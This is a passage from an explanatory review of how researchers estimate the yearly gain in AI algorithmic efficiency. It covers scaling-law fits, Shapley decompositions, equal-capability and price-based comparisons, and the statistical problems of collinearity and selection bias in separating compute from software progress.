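Even these intervals don't reflect some modeling choices. For D, Ho and colleagues used the size of the training set, although some developers train on the same text hundreds of times. When they instead counted every token processed, the median in the final version fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, a 16-fold gain each year. They prefer dataset size because repeating the same text brings diminishing returns. A formula that allowed for this gave 3.4 months, or 5.8 if they assumed a single pass wherever the number of passes was unknown.

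They also set E, the loss of a perfect predictor, to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. As a check, they fitted E instead, and the doubling time changed little. But the fitted E for WikiText-103 was about zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every next word. The check therefore does not show how a realistic value of E would affect the doubling time.

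At one doubling every 7.5 months, efficiency rises about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. No comparison in their dataset shows an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the efficiency gain in small training runs, they could account for less than 100-fold.

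Ho and colleagues also estimated the contribution of the Transformer by allowing Transformers to have a lower loss than other designs of the same size, date and training data. In the final version, switching to a Transformer was equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 23% of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress. The estimate is for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP.

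### Parameter efficiency or data efficiency

The estimate for compute is much more stable than the estimates for its two components. In the first version, the 95% interval for α_year ran from −0.058 to 0.032 and that for β_year from −0.002 to 0.080. Both intervals include zero, so neither parameter efficiency nor data efficiency showed statistically significant growth. The combined doubling time was still significant, because resampled datasets with a high α_year had a low β_year, and vice versa.

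This is because progress over time can reduce either the penalty for having too few parameters or the penalty for having too little data. Suppose a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The newer method may use its parameters better, or it may learn more from each token. To tell these apart, researchers need both models with few parameters but plenty of data and models with many parameters but little data, from early and late years alike. If most models fall in between, researchers can attribute the progress to either term with little effect on the fit's predictions.

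Adding the Transformer term greatly changed the split between parameter and data efficiency. In the first version, α_year went from 0.004 to −0.035, while β_year rose from 0.036 to 0.055. Taken literally, these estimates mean that methods other than the Transformer were getting worse at using parameters, with efficiency halving about every 19 months, and very quickly getting better at using data. This split is implausible. The combined doubling time implied by the estimates, about 5.7 months, is shorter than before but still plausible.

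The first version's T_D of 9 months and T_N of 12 years therefore do not show that researchers mainly found ways to learn more from data. The image study found that progress mostly made better use of compute, but this does not necessarily contradict such a conclusion. The image study's two terms were compute and data, while the language study used parameters and data, so "data efficiency" means something different in each.

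### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications, using 15 formulas with six settings each. The formulas differed in whether efficiency grew for parameters, data or both, in which constants varied between benchmarks, and in whether the exponents α and β could change. The six settings controlled a penalty on large coefficients, which reduces the risk of fitting noise.

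To choose between the formulas, they used leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the data, fitted each formula to the others and predicted the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every model and averaged the squared errors. A formula with too many adjustable constants can match the noise in the data used to fit it, but this does not help it predict the loss of a model that was left out.

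Ho and colleagues preferred a formula with separate values of A and B for each benchmark and the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Another formula predicted slightly better in the final version, with an error of 0.042 against 0.048, but it had a different rate of progress for each benchmark, and they wanted a single rate. The next table shows the average squared errors for the formulas most relevant to the cause of progress. The ranges cover the six penalty settings.

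| Formula | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows with the date (preferred) | 0.049–0.050 | 0.047–0.048 |
| Same, but Transformers have their own exponents | 0.050–0.053 | 0.044–0.045 |
| Efficiency grows and exponents change with the date | 0.049–0.051 | 0.046–0.049 |
| Only the exponents change with the date | 0.063–0.065 | 0.051–0.064 |
| No progress | 0.063–0.067 | 0.063–0.065 |
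| No progress, but Transformers have their own exponents | 0.064–0.065 | 0.057–0.059 |

The formulas without progress predict clearly worse than the preferred one, which is good evidence that something besides model size and quantity of data improved. The kind of improvement is much less clear. Growing efficiency with fixed exponents corresponds to ordinary innovations, and larger exponents correspond to scale-dependent ones. In the first version, the formula with separate exponents for Transformers predicted slightly worse than the preferred one at every penalty setting. Corrections to the data reversed this in the final version, where it predicted slightly better at every setting.

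A small example shows why the fits are so close. Suppose that a dataset contains old models from small training runs, with a loss of 4.0, and new models from large runs, with a loss of 3.0. Two explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| | Old method, small run | New method, small run | Old method, large run | New method, large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method helps equally at every scale | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
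| Method helps mostly at large scale | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The two explanations make different predictions only for the two middle columns, where the dataset has no models. Cross-validation removes one model at a time, so the removed model is always from the first or last column, where both explanations predict correctly. Real data are less extreme, since some recent models are small. But there are almost no large old models, because nobody had the compute to train them.

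Cross-validation thus tests whether a formula can predict another model similar to those already in the data. Up to three models can come from the same paper, so some may remain in the data when another is held out. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of such models. A harder test would remove all the largest models at once, or all those from the last two years. Even that would not substitute for training a large model with an old method. This limitation matters because, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, growth in compute may explain most of what earlier studies measured as progress over time.

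Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible, partly because the formula with only changing exponents predicted little better than one with no progress. This evidence is weak because the formula, as printed, makes the exponents depend on the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. An exponent could then change noticeably only if its coefficient were very large, which the penalty discourages. In the final version, removing the penalty lowered this formula's error from about 0.064 to 0.051, although it made no such difference in the first version.

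### Shapley decomposition

Doubling times describe how fast efficiency grew, but dividing an actual improvement among its causes also requires a rule for the order in which to count them. Erdil and Besiroglu, and then Ho and colleagues, used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every possible order.

Suppose more compute alone would cut the loss by 0.5, better methods alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.7.

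| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Methods first | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Compute gets 0.45 of the 0.7 improvement (64%), and methods get 0.25 (36%). The shares always add up to the whole improvement. Three causes have six possible orders and four have 24, but the calculation is the same.

Nobody observes what compute alone or methods alone would have done, so the researchers estimate it from the fitted formula, for example by calculating the loss it predicts for a 2012 method with the parameters and data of a 2021 model. The next table gives some of the published shares. They are shares of the gain in accuracy for image classifiers, and of the fall in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) for language models. The language figures come from the final version. The last column includes everything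 the formula attributes to the date.

| Change | More compute (images) or parameters (language) | More data | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 35% | none | 65% |
| Images: AlexNet to ViT-e | 44% | 15% | 42% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
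| Language: 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

For image classifiers, software progress accounted for 25–70% of the improvement and compute for 30–55%. Epoch AI summarizes this as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. For language models, Epoch AI attributes 60–95% of the improvement to growth in compute and data together and 5–40% to algorithms. The comparable figure for images is 55%, the sum of compute and data. Scaling still seems to have mattered more in language, and in both fields its share was larger in later years. Parameter efficiency does not appear in the table because its share in the final version was almost always zero. Because the split is so unstable, that zero is weak evidence about whether methods became better at using parameters.

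These percentages divide credit for the progress between the two causes. They do not measure how much progress would have been lost without one of them. In the example where the loss fell by 0.7, better methods alone would have cut it by 0.3. Without more compute, 0.4 of the improvement would therefore have disappeared, which is 57% of the total, compared with compute's Shapley share of 64%. Without better methods, 0.2 would have disappeared, or 29%. These two amounts add up to only 0.6, because either cause could have produced the remaining 0.1 by itself. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.1 evenly, which is a reasonable way to divide credit.

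The shares also depend on which two models are compared. Software progress accounts for 65% of ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet but only 25% of BiT-L's lead over ResNeXt-101, partly because compute grew much more between the second pair. Training BiT-L with less compute would have raised the share of software progress without any new algorithm. Ho and colleagues calculated the shares from single best estimates, without uncertainty intervals, and describe them as illustrative.

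The gains that the formula attributes to the date can come from much more than new methods. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training set without changing its size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this one change in data had the same effect as almost four years of progress. They expect such cases to be rare in their dataset. They also calculate that longer context, meaning more preceding text for the model to use in each prediction, may have reduced loss 10–60% as much as all the progress they attribute to algorithms.

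Finally, Shapley values treat each cause as if it could change without affecting the others, although in practice one can lead to another. Ho and colleagues point out that the Transformer may have made it worthwhile to use far more compute. If so, some of the improvement credited to larger training runs happened only because of a new method, and the decomposition cannot show this.

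## Comparing models of equal capability

A more direct method needs fewer assumptions about how models scale than the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to historical losses. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds successive models that reach it, and measures how fast the training compute they needed fell. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image classifiers, using the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet as the fixed level. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Hernandez and Brown found that reaching this level took 97.7% less compute by 2019, a gain of more than 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

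### From two models to a yearly rate

For two equally capable models, the calculation is:

efficiency gain per year = (C_old / C_new)^(1/T)

If two models are equally capable, the yearly gain in training efficiency is (C_old/C_new)^(1/T), where C_old and C_new are the training compute of the older and newer models and T is the number of years between their releases. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, so the gain was at least 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run, even though it is smaller.

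Often no two models match in capability, but a pair that used similar amounts of training compute can be compared instead. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released a little over five years later, used about the same amount but does much better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result was roughly 40 to 4,000 times as much, or an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. This estimate may be too low, because the later models in the comparison also had better methods and data, which makes compute look more useful than it was. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so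 part of its advantage comes from compute used while answering.

A long gap between releases makes the yearly rate much more reliable. If each of the two compute estimates is accurate to within a factor of 3, their ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 4.7. An error of that size changes the yearly rate by a factor of 1.4 if the releases are five years apart, but by a factor of about 500 if they are three months apart.

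Real differences between companies cause the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The formula turns this into a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. Had the releases been a year apart, the same difference would have given a fivefold gain. The two companies needed different amounts of compute to reach a similar level, which does not mean that methods improved fivefold in that month. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes a larger difference among three model families, which reached the same score on a common-sense test with compute that differed more than tenfold, although none of them used distillation.

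### The regression on the capability index

Using many models at once reduces the influence of any one pair. The Rosetta Stone paper does this with the straight line introduced earlier:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the software. The paper uses the original scale of the capability index, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within each of the three Llama families, compute varies but software does not. The average k for these families was 0.168, so ten times more compute raises the score by about 0.39.

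The researchers then subtracted k × ln(compute) from the capability of each frontier model. What remained was b, which rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant when b rises by Δb, ln(compute) has to fall by Δb/k. This gives the main estimate:

efficiency gain per year = e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Across the three families and their 95% intervals, the result ranges from 1 to 50.

The second estimate comes from fitting a regression on compute and date to all the models by ordinary least squares, the standard method. It is 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.

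The third estimate, which the researchers call direct observation, returns to the equal-capability method. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they fitted a line through the first model with known compute and every later model that used less compute than all before it. Ten bands had enough models to fit a line, and in these the compute required fell 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

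Most of the disagreement comes from k. The capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and compute and software together have to account for this:

0.55 = k × (yearly growth in ln(compute) + yearly growth in ln(efficiency))

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its logarithm grows by 1.5. Choosing k then fixes the growth in efficiency, as the table shows.

| Source of k | k | Compute's share of progress | Efficiency gain from the equation | Published estimate |
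|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 60% | 2.7 | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 55% | 3.5 | 4 (1–10) |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 46% | 5.9 | 6 (1–50) |
| Ordinary least squares | about 0.12 | 34% | 19 | 20 (7–40) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 33% | 22 | 20 (7–50) |

Changing k from 0.22 to 0.12 raises the estimate of software progress about eightfold but leaves the total unchanged. The highest value of k is probably too high because the method used to estimate it leaves out dates, and so attributes to compute some improvements that came from better software in newer models. Ordinary least squares accounts for dates, but errors in recorded compute make its estimate of k too low. Comparing models within a family avoids the first problem and reduces the second, but only 12 models can be compared this way. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result, though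 they found no strong reason to exclude it.

Direct observation needs no value of k, but its bands are wide. By the main estimate, a 0.3-unit difference corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. A small new model at the bottom of a band can therefore look far more efficient than an older model at the top, even if both used the same software.

### Scher's estimate

Scher applied the equal-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every five-point step on the index, Scher found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Lines fitted to these models gave twelve yearly rates of decline in compute, with a median of 16-fold. Averaging the logarithms of the rates, with more weight for scores that had better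 data, gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The rates differ greatly between scores, at about twofold a year for a score of 50 and 30,000-fold for 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Scher's main analysis leaves out models with less certain compute estimates. Including them adds Grok 4, and the rates for the four highest scores then range from 145 million-fold to 26 quadrillion-fold a year. Each of these rates is based on only three record holders, all released within about three months. Scher gave those scores no weight in the average.

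Averaging reduces the effect of such outliers. A critic argued in the comments that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 produced the high result because their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44.

A more persistent problem is that models with underestimated compute are more likely to set record lows. If Epoch AI puts one model's compute far too low, that model becomes a record holder and steepens the line, whereas an overestimate matters only for the first model to reach a score. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because a few models had wrong compute figures. Newer models may also have been trained more for the tested benchmarks, and Scher scored reasoning models at their highest setting without counting the compute they used to answer.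 Scher's best guess, which also draws on other research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### From falling prices to efficiency

Prices are easier to find than training compute, but a comparison in dollars has to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Hardware performance per dollar improved about sixfold, which leaves a 100-fold reduction from everything else, or 1.9-fold a year.

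Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the price of using models instead of training them. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. An earlier analysis of prices per token had found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. With the cost of the whole benchmark as their outcome, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this regression:

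log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

The logit of a score is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The regression includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year.

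Turning this into an efficiency gain took two more steps. The first was to restrict the data to models with openly available weights. Any company can host these, so competition should keep prices close to costs, and a fall in price should not simply reflect a fall in profit margins. This restriction lowered the rate to 4.6-fold a year. The second step was to divide by the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar, about 1.43-fold, which left 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

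This result depends strongly on which models are included. With all 72 open-weight prices instead of the 35 from competitive models, the adjusted rate is 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. The rate also depends on capability. Across all companies, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest.

Even a perfect price series measures only the efficiency of running models, which can change separately from the efficiency of training them. For example, training a small model on extra text lowers the price of a given capability but raises the compute needed to train for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the fall in prices to distillation from large models that keep improving. The fall in prices may therefore be similar to the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining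 only by coincidence.

### Less compute or more capability

Efficiency gains can be measured by the compute saved in reaching the same capability or by the capability gained from the same compute. The Rosetta Stone paper also used the second method, comparing frontier models with later ones that used about the same compute. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. At a k of 0.168, that median corresponds to an 11-fold efficiency gain a year, close to the 10-fold median from the first method.

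The two directions always agree if better software only raises b. If it also changes the slope k, they can differ even with perfect data. Suppose ten times more compute adds 10 points with an old method and 12 with a new one, and at 10²⁴ FLOP the old method reaches 140 points and the new one 148. The new method can reach 140 points with 4.6 times less compute, but the old method would need 6.3 times more compute to reach 148.

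Distillation creates a larger gap. It needs an existing teacher model, so it quickly lowers the compute needed for an old capability but does less to advance the frontier. Scher therefore distinguishes "catch-up" progress from frontier progress, and presents the 60-fold rate as catch-up only. That rate could hardly apply to the frontier, because at a k of 0.168, a 57-fold gain would add 0.68 units a year from software alone, but frontier models improved by only 0.55 units a year even with growing compute. Catch-up is still the relevant rate for estimating how soon many companies could build today's best models.

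The two directions can also give different estimates for statistical reasons. *The Price of Progress* fitted both to the same 53 prices for GPQA Diamond. With price as the outcome, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. With the score as the outcome, its logit rose by 0.68 a year at a fixed price and by 0.57 for each tenfold increase in price (the published coefficients are consistent with each other only if prices are in base-10 logarithms). This implies that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or 16-fold, a year. The estimates differ because the points scatter around the fitted line. Noise in the scores makes the first fit underestimate the fall, and noise in the prices makes the second overestimate it.

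### The estimates together

The table lists estimates based on existing models, including estimates from fitted scaling laws and time horizons. Some ranges are statistical intervals, while others show only how far the results varied.

| Estimate | Method | Data | Efficiency gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fitted scaling formula | About 100 image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
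| Ho and colleagues, final version | Fitted scaling formula | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 3.0 | 1.4–10,000 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in time horizons and compute | Frontier language models | 3.6 | 2–37 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main | k from model families | 12 Llama models for k, frontier models for b | 6 | 1–50 (three families) |
| Same paper, least squares | Regression on compute and date | Models with known compute | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
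| Same paper, direct observation | Record-low compute | Ten bands of capability | 10 | 2–400 (across bands) |
| Scher, median | Record-low compute | Up to 80 models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 (across scores) |
| Scher, weighted average | Record-low compute | Same models | 57 | 2–30,000 (across scores) |
| Scher, best guess | Judgment | Own results and other research | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price at a fixed score, for running models | 35 open-weight prices, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
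| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgment | Published estimates | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023, while the Rosetta Stone paper and Scher also cover reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. If efficiency otherwise triples each year, a single tenfold gain within two years raises the average growth to 9.5-fold a year. An estimate from those two years would then be a poor guide to a later period without a similar gain.

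The choice of estimates also affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute or staff. It assumes that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives *The Price of Progress* half the weight in this figure because the model concerns the cost of running AI researchers. The rest goes to three older or narrower training estimates, and none to the faster ones from the Rosetta Stone paper or Scher. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

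## Why compute and software progress are hard to separate

Nearly all the estimates in the last table come from historical models, and frontier developers used more compute almost every year. Because compute rose over time, the data contain little information about the separate effects of compute and date. When models released in the same year differ in compute, they usually also differ in the quality of their methods. More models and better records would narrow the ranges of the estimates but would not solve either problem.

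### When compute grows at a constant rate

Suppose that loss follows this rule, using natural logarithms:

ln(loss) = a − b × ln(compute) − c × year

Here b is the benefit of compute, and c is the yearly benefit of better software at fixed compute. As in the earlier regressions, their ratio gives the efficiency gain per year, e^(c/b). Now suppose that every model lies on a trend in which ln(compute) grows by 1.4 a year, or about fourfold. Compute then depends only on the year, as ln(compute) = m + 1.4 × year, and the rule becomes:

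ln(loss) = (a − bm) − (1.4b + c) × year

The data reveal only the sum 1.4b + c. Statisticians call this exact collinearity. The table shows two explanations with the same sum.

| | Mostly compute | About half software |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of compute, b | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Yearly benefit of software, c | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Yearly fall in ln(loss), 1.4b + c | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Compute's share of progress | 93% | 47% |
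| Software progress per year, e^(c/b) | 1.1-fold | 5-fold |

The two explanations predict the same loss for every model in the data, so neither more models on the same trend nor perfect measurement would help distinguish them. Many other combinations of b and software progress fit equally well. As b falls from 0.107 towards zero, the implied software progress rises from zero without limit.

Outside information about b can break the tie, such as the comparisons within Llama families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

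### When the correlation is high but not perfect

In real data, some recent models are small, so the correlation between compute and the date is below 1. The regression then has an answer, but an imprecise one. Compared with data in which compute and the date are unrelated, a correlation of r multiplies the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, by:

1 / √(1 − r²)

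If compute and date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error on the estimated effect of compute is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Only about a tenth of the variation in compute is independent of the date, so a researcher would need about ten times as many models to regain the lost precision. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 7.1 times as large, and the researcher would need 50 times as many models.

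The errors in b and c also offset each other. If chance makes the estimated effect of compute too small, the estimated effect of the date tends to be too large. Suppose b is 0.05 and c is 0.08, as in the second explanation above, and the standard error of b would be 0.005 if compute and date were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, it is 0.016. If the estimate of b is one standard error too low, the estimate of c will typically be about 0.022 too high, and estimated software progress will be 20-fold a year instead of fivefold. An equal error in the other direction gives 2.4-fold. In both cases, the combined rate, 1.4b + c, hardly changes.

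Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of separating compute from software progress as a limitation of their study, since developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time. Including small models helps a great deal because it widens the range of compute among models of similar age. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, which cover only two and a half years, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The estimates then depend mainly on comparisons between models of similar age, which are fair only if the models with more compute did not also have better or worse methods.

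### Selection bias

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted gives all developers in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much a model's data efficiency differs from what its date predicts:

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀) + ε)

A model with an ε of 0.7 learns about twice as much from each token as is typical for its date. By definition, ε averages zero and is uncorrelated with the date. But ε, which no database records, can be correlated with the amount of data or compute, because developers choose how much to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

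To simplify the mathematics, Whitfill assumes that the model has so many parameters that their penalty vanishes, and that E, the loss of a perfect predictor, is zero. Taking logarithms then gives:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

A researcher who cannot observe ε has to leave out the last term. If developers with more data also have better methods, the regression credits their whole advantage to the data. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Let s be the yearly growth in ln D, and let κ be the average change in ε for each unit of ln D among models of the same date. Whitfill's results can then be written as follows, for a large number of models:

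estimated β = β × (1 + κ)

estimated β_year = β_year − β × κ × s

The two errors cancel in the total yearly improvement, βs + β_year, so the regression gets the total right and the split wrong. For the growth rate of data efficiency, g_D = β_year/β, the result is:

estimated g_D = (g_D − κs) / (1 + κ)

Whitfill proves that the error in this rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln D. The regression therefore understates software progress if better methods tend to be used with more data, and overstates it if they tend to be used with less. The proof assumes that training sets grew over time, that more data and later dates both reduce loss, and that κ is above −1. If κ were below −1, the regression would imply that more data makes models worse, which a researcher would notice.

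The same algebra works with compute in place of data. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which compute grows by 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale and true software progress is threefold a year.

| Efficiency of a developer with 10 times the compute of its rivals | Compute's estimated share of progress | Estimated software progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times theirs | 67% | 2.0-fold |
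| The same | 56% | 3.0-fold |
| 0.63 times theirs | 45% | 5.6-fold |

Whitfill simulated how large the bias could be, using the actual training set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The simulation used a β of 0.37 and a true data efficiency growth rate of 45% a year, with 1,000 random draws of ε for each correlation between ε and dataset size. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated a growth rate of only 16.5%. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much ε varies, which nobody knows. But the relationship need not be extreme to produce errors this large. By the formula above, the two results imply a κ of about 0.25 in either direction, which means that developers with ten times more data are 1.8 times as efficient, or less efficient by the same factor.

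### The direction of the bias

Whitfill finds it hard to say which sign is more likely. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods may need less data. In Whitfill's hypothetical, Anthropic's methods are so good that it can beat xAI's best model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic only wants the leading model, it has no reason to use more.

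Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares developers that have a lot of compute with those that have about a tenth as much, and finds advantages on both sides. The richer companies can run more experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some innovations also work better in large training runs. The poorer companies have a stronger reason to economize, and they can try riskier ideas because a failed training run costs them less. They can also train on the outputs of their rivals' models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI considers distillation their biggest advantage and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several. It also guesses that the poorer companies do not innovate faster. If so, distillation weakens the correlation between compute and software progress, while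 better research at the richer companies strengthens it.

How researchers choose models can also create a negative correlation between training compute and efficiency. A model trained with little compute attracts attention mainly when it performs unusually well, whereas one trained with a lot of compute gets into most databases even if it performs worse than expected. A study limited to notable models may therefore contain efficient small models and inefficient large ones, which makes software progress look faster than it was.

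### Differences between developers

Selection bias requires software quality to vary between models of the same age, and it varies a lot. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's o1 came out a few months earlier and performed similarly on some benchmarks, but Epoch's speculative estimate for its training compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a larger gain. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. If software progress is threefold a year, that is three and a half years of improvement. The company attributes the gain to tens of changes in the network design, optimizer, training objective and data. It has far fewer chips than the leading developers, and writes that this left it "only one way: algorithmic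 efficiency." This fits the negative correlation in Whitfill's argument, where developers with less compute have better methods.

The size of Magic's lead depends on the test. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its method is 48 times as efficient on private computer code, 127 times on solutions to mathematics problems, 120 times on computer science papers and 21 times on mathematics papers. Its lead over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is about the same as its lead over DeepSeek on code, but only 15 times on solutions to mathematics problems. A single number for each developer's quality hides these differences. Magic chose its training data and tests with coding and AI research in mind and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sports, where its lead is probably much smaller. The comparison leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT because Magic could not measure their loss.

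Despite such gaps, studies often treat software progress as common to all developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* makes this assumption in its model and describes it as a simplification.

### Adding a term for each developer

Mertens and colleagues let efficiency differ between developers. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing, and fitted this regression:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

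The period term measures progress shared by all developers. The developer term measures how much better one developer's models score than small developers' models with the same compute and from the same period. Dividing the developer term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives an efficiency factor. DeepSeek's term is 0.28, so its factor is 10^(0.28/0.79), or 2.3. Microsoft's factor is 60.5.

With this term included, the estimated benefit of compute comes from comparing larger and smaller models by the same developer, so a company whose methods are always twice as efficient as its rivals' no longer biases the result. The term therefore removes an important part of Whitfill's ε, but it doesn't show why one company is more efficient. Mertens and colleagues call this efficiency advantage "secret sauce", and it can include better data, fine-tuning, engineering or the use of a teacher model.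 Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia made its efficient Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model, so part of these companies' apparent advantage may be compute that went into other models.

The developer term stays the same from 2022 to 2025, so it cannot account for a company whose methods improve faster than its rivals'. If that company also increases its compute faster, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of its better methods. Among models by the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and period. A company can choose to use its best methods in its largest training runs, so selection bias can also occur within a single company.

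The results on the direction of the bias are also mixed. Every major developer is more efficient than the small ones, which suggests a positive correlation between compute and quality. Among developers, however, those with larger models tend to be less efficient, though this result is not statistically significant. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated factors are about 9 to 13, but the margins of error are so wide that the data are consistent with no advantage. These companies have few models in the data, so their quality is hard to separate from the effect of their size.

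Shared progress is also hard to estimate precisely. This table shows the results of applying the same conversion to the published coefficients for smaller groups of models. The first period ended in September 2023, and the last ran from July 2024 to March 2025.

| Models included | Gain in logit(score) from 10 times more compute | Shared efficiency gain from first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
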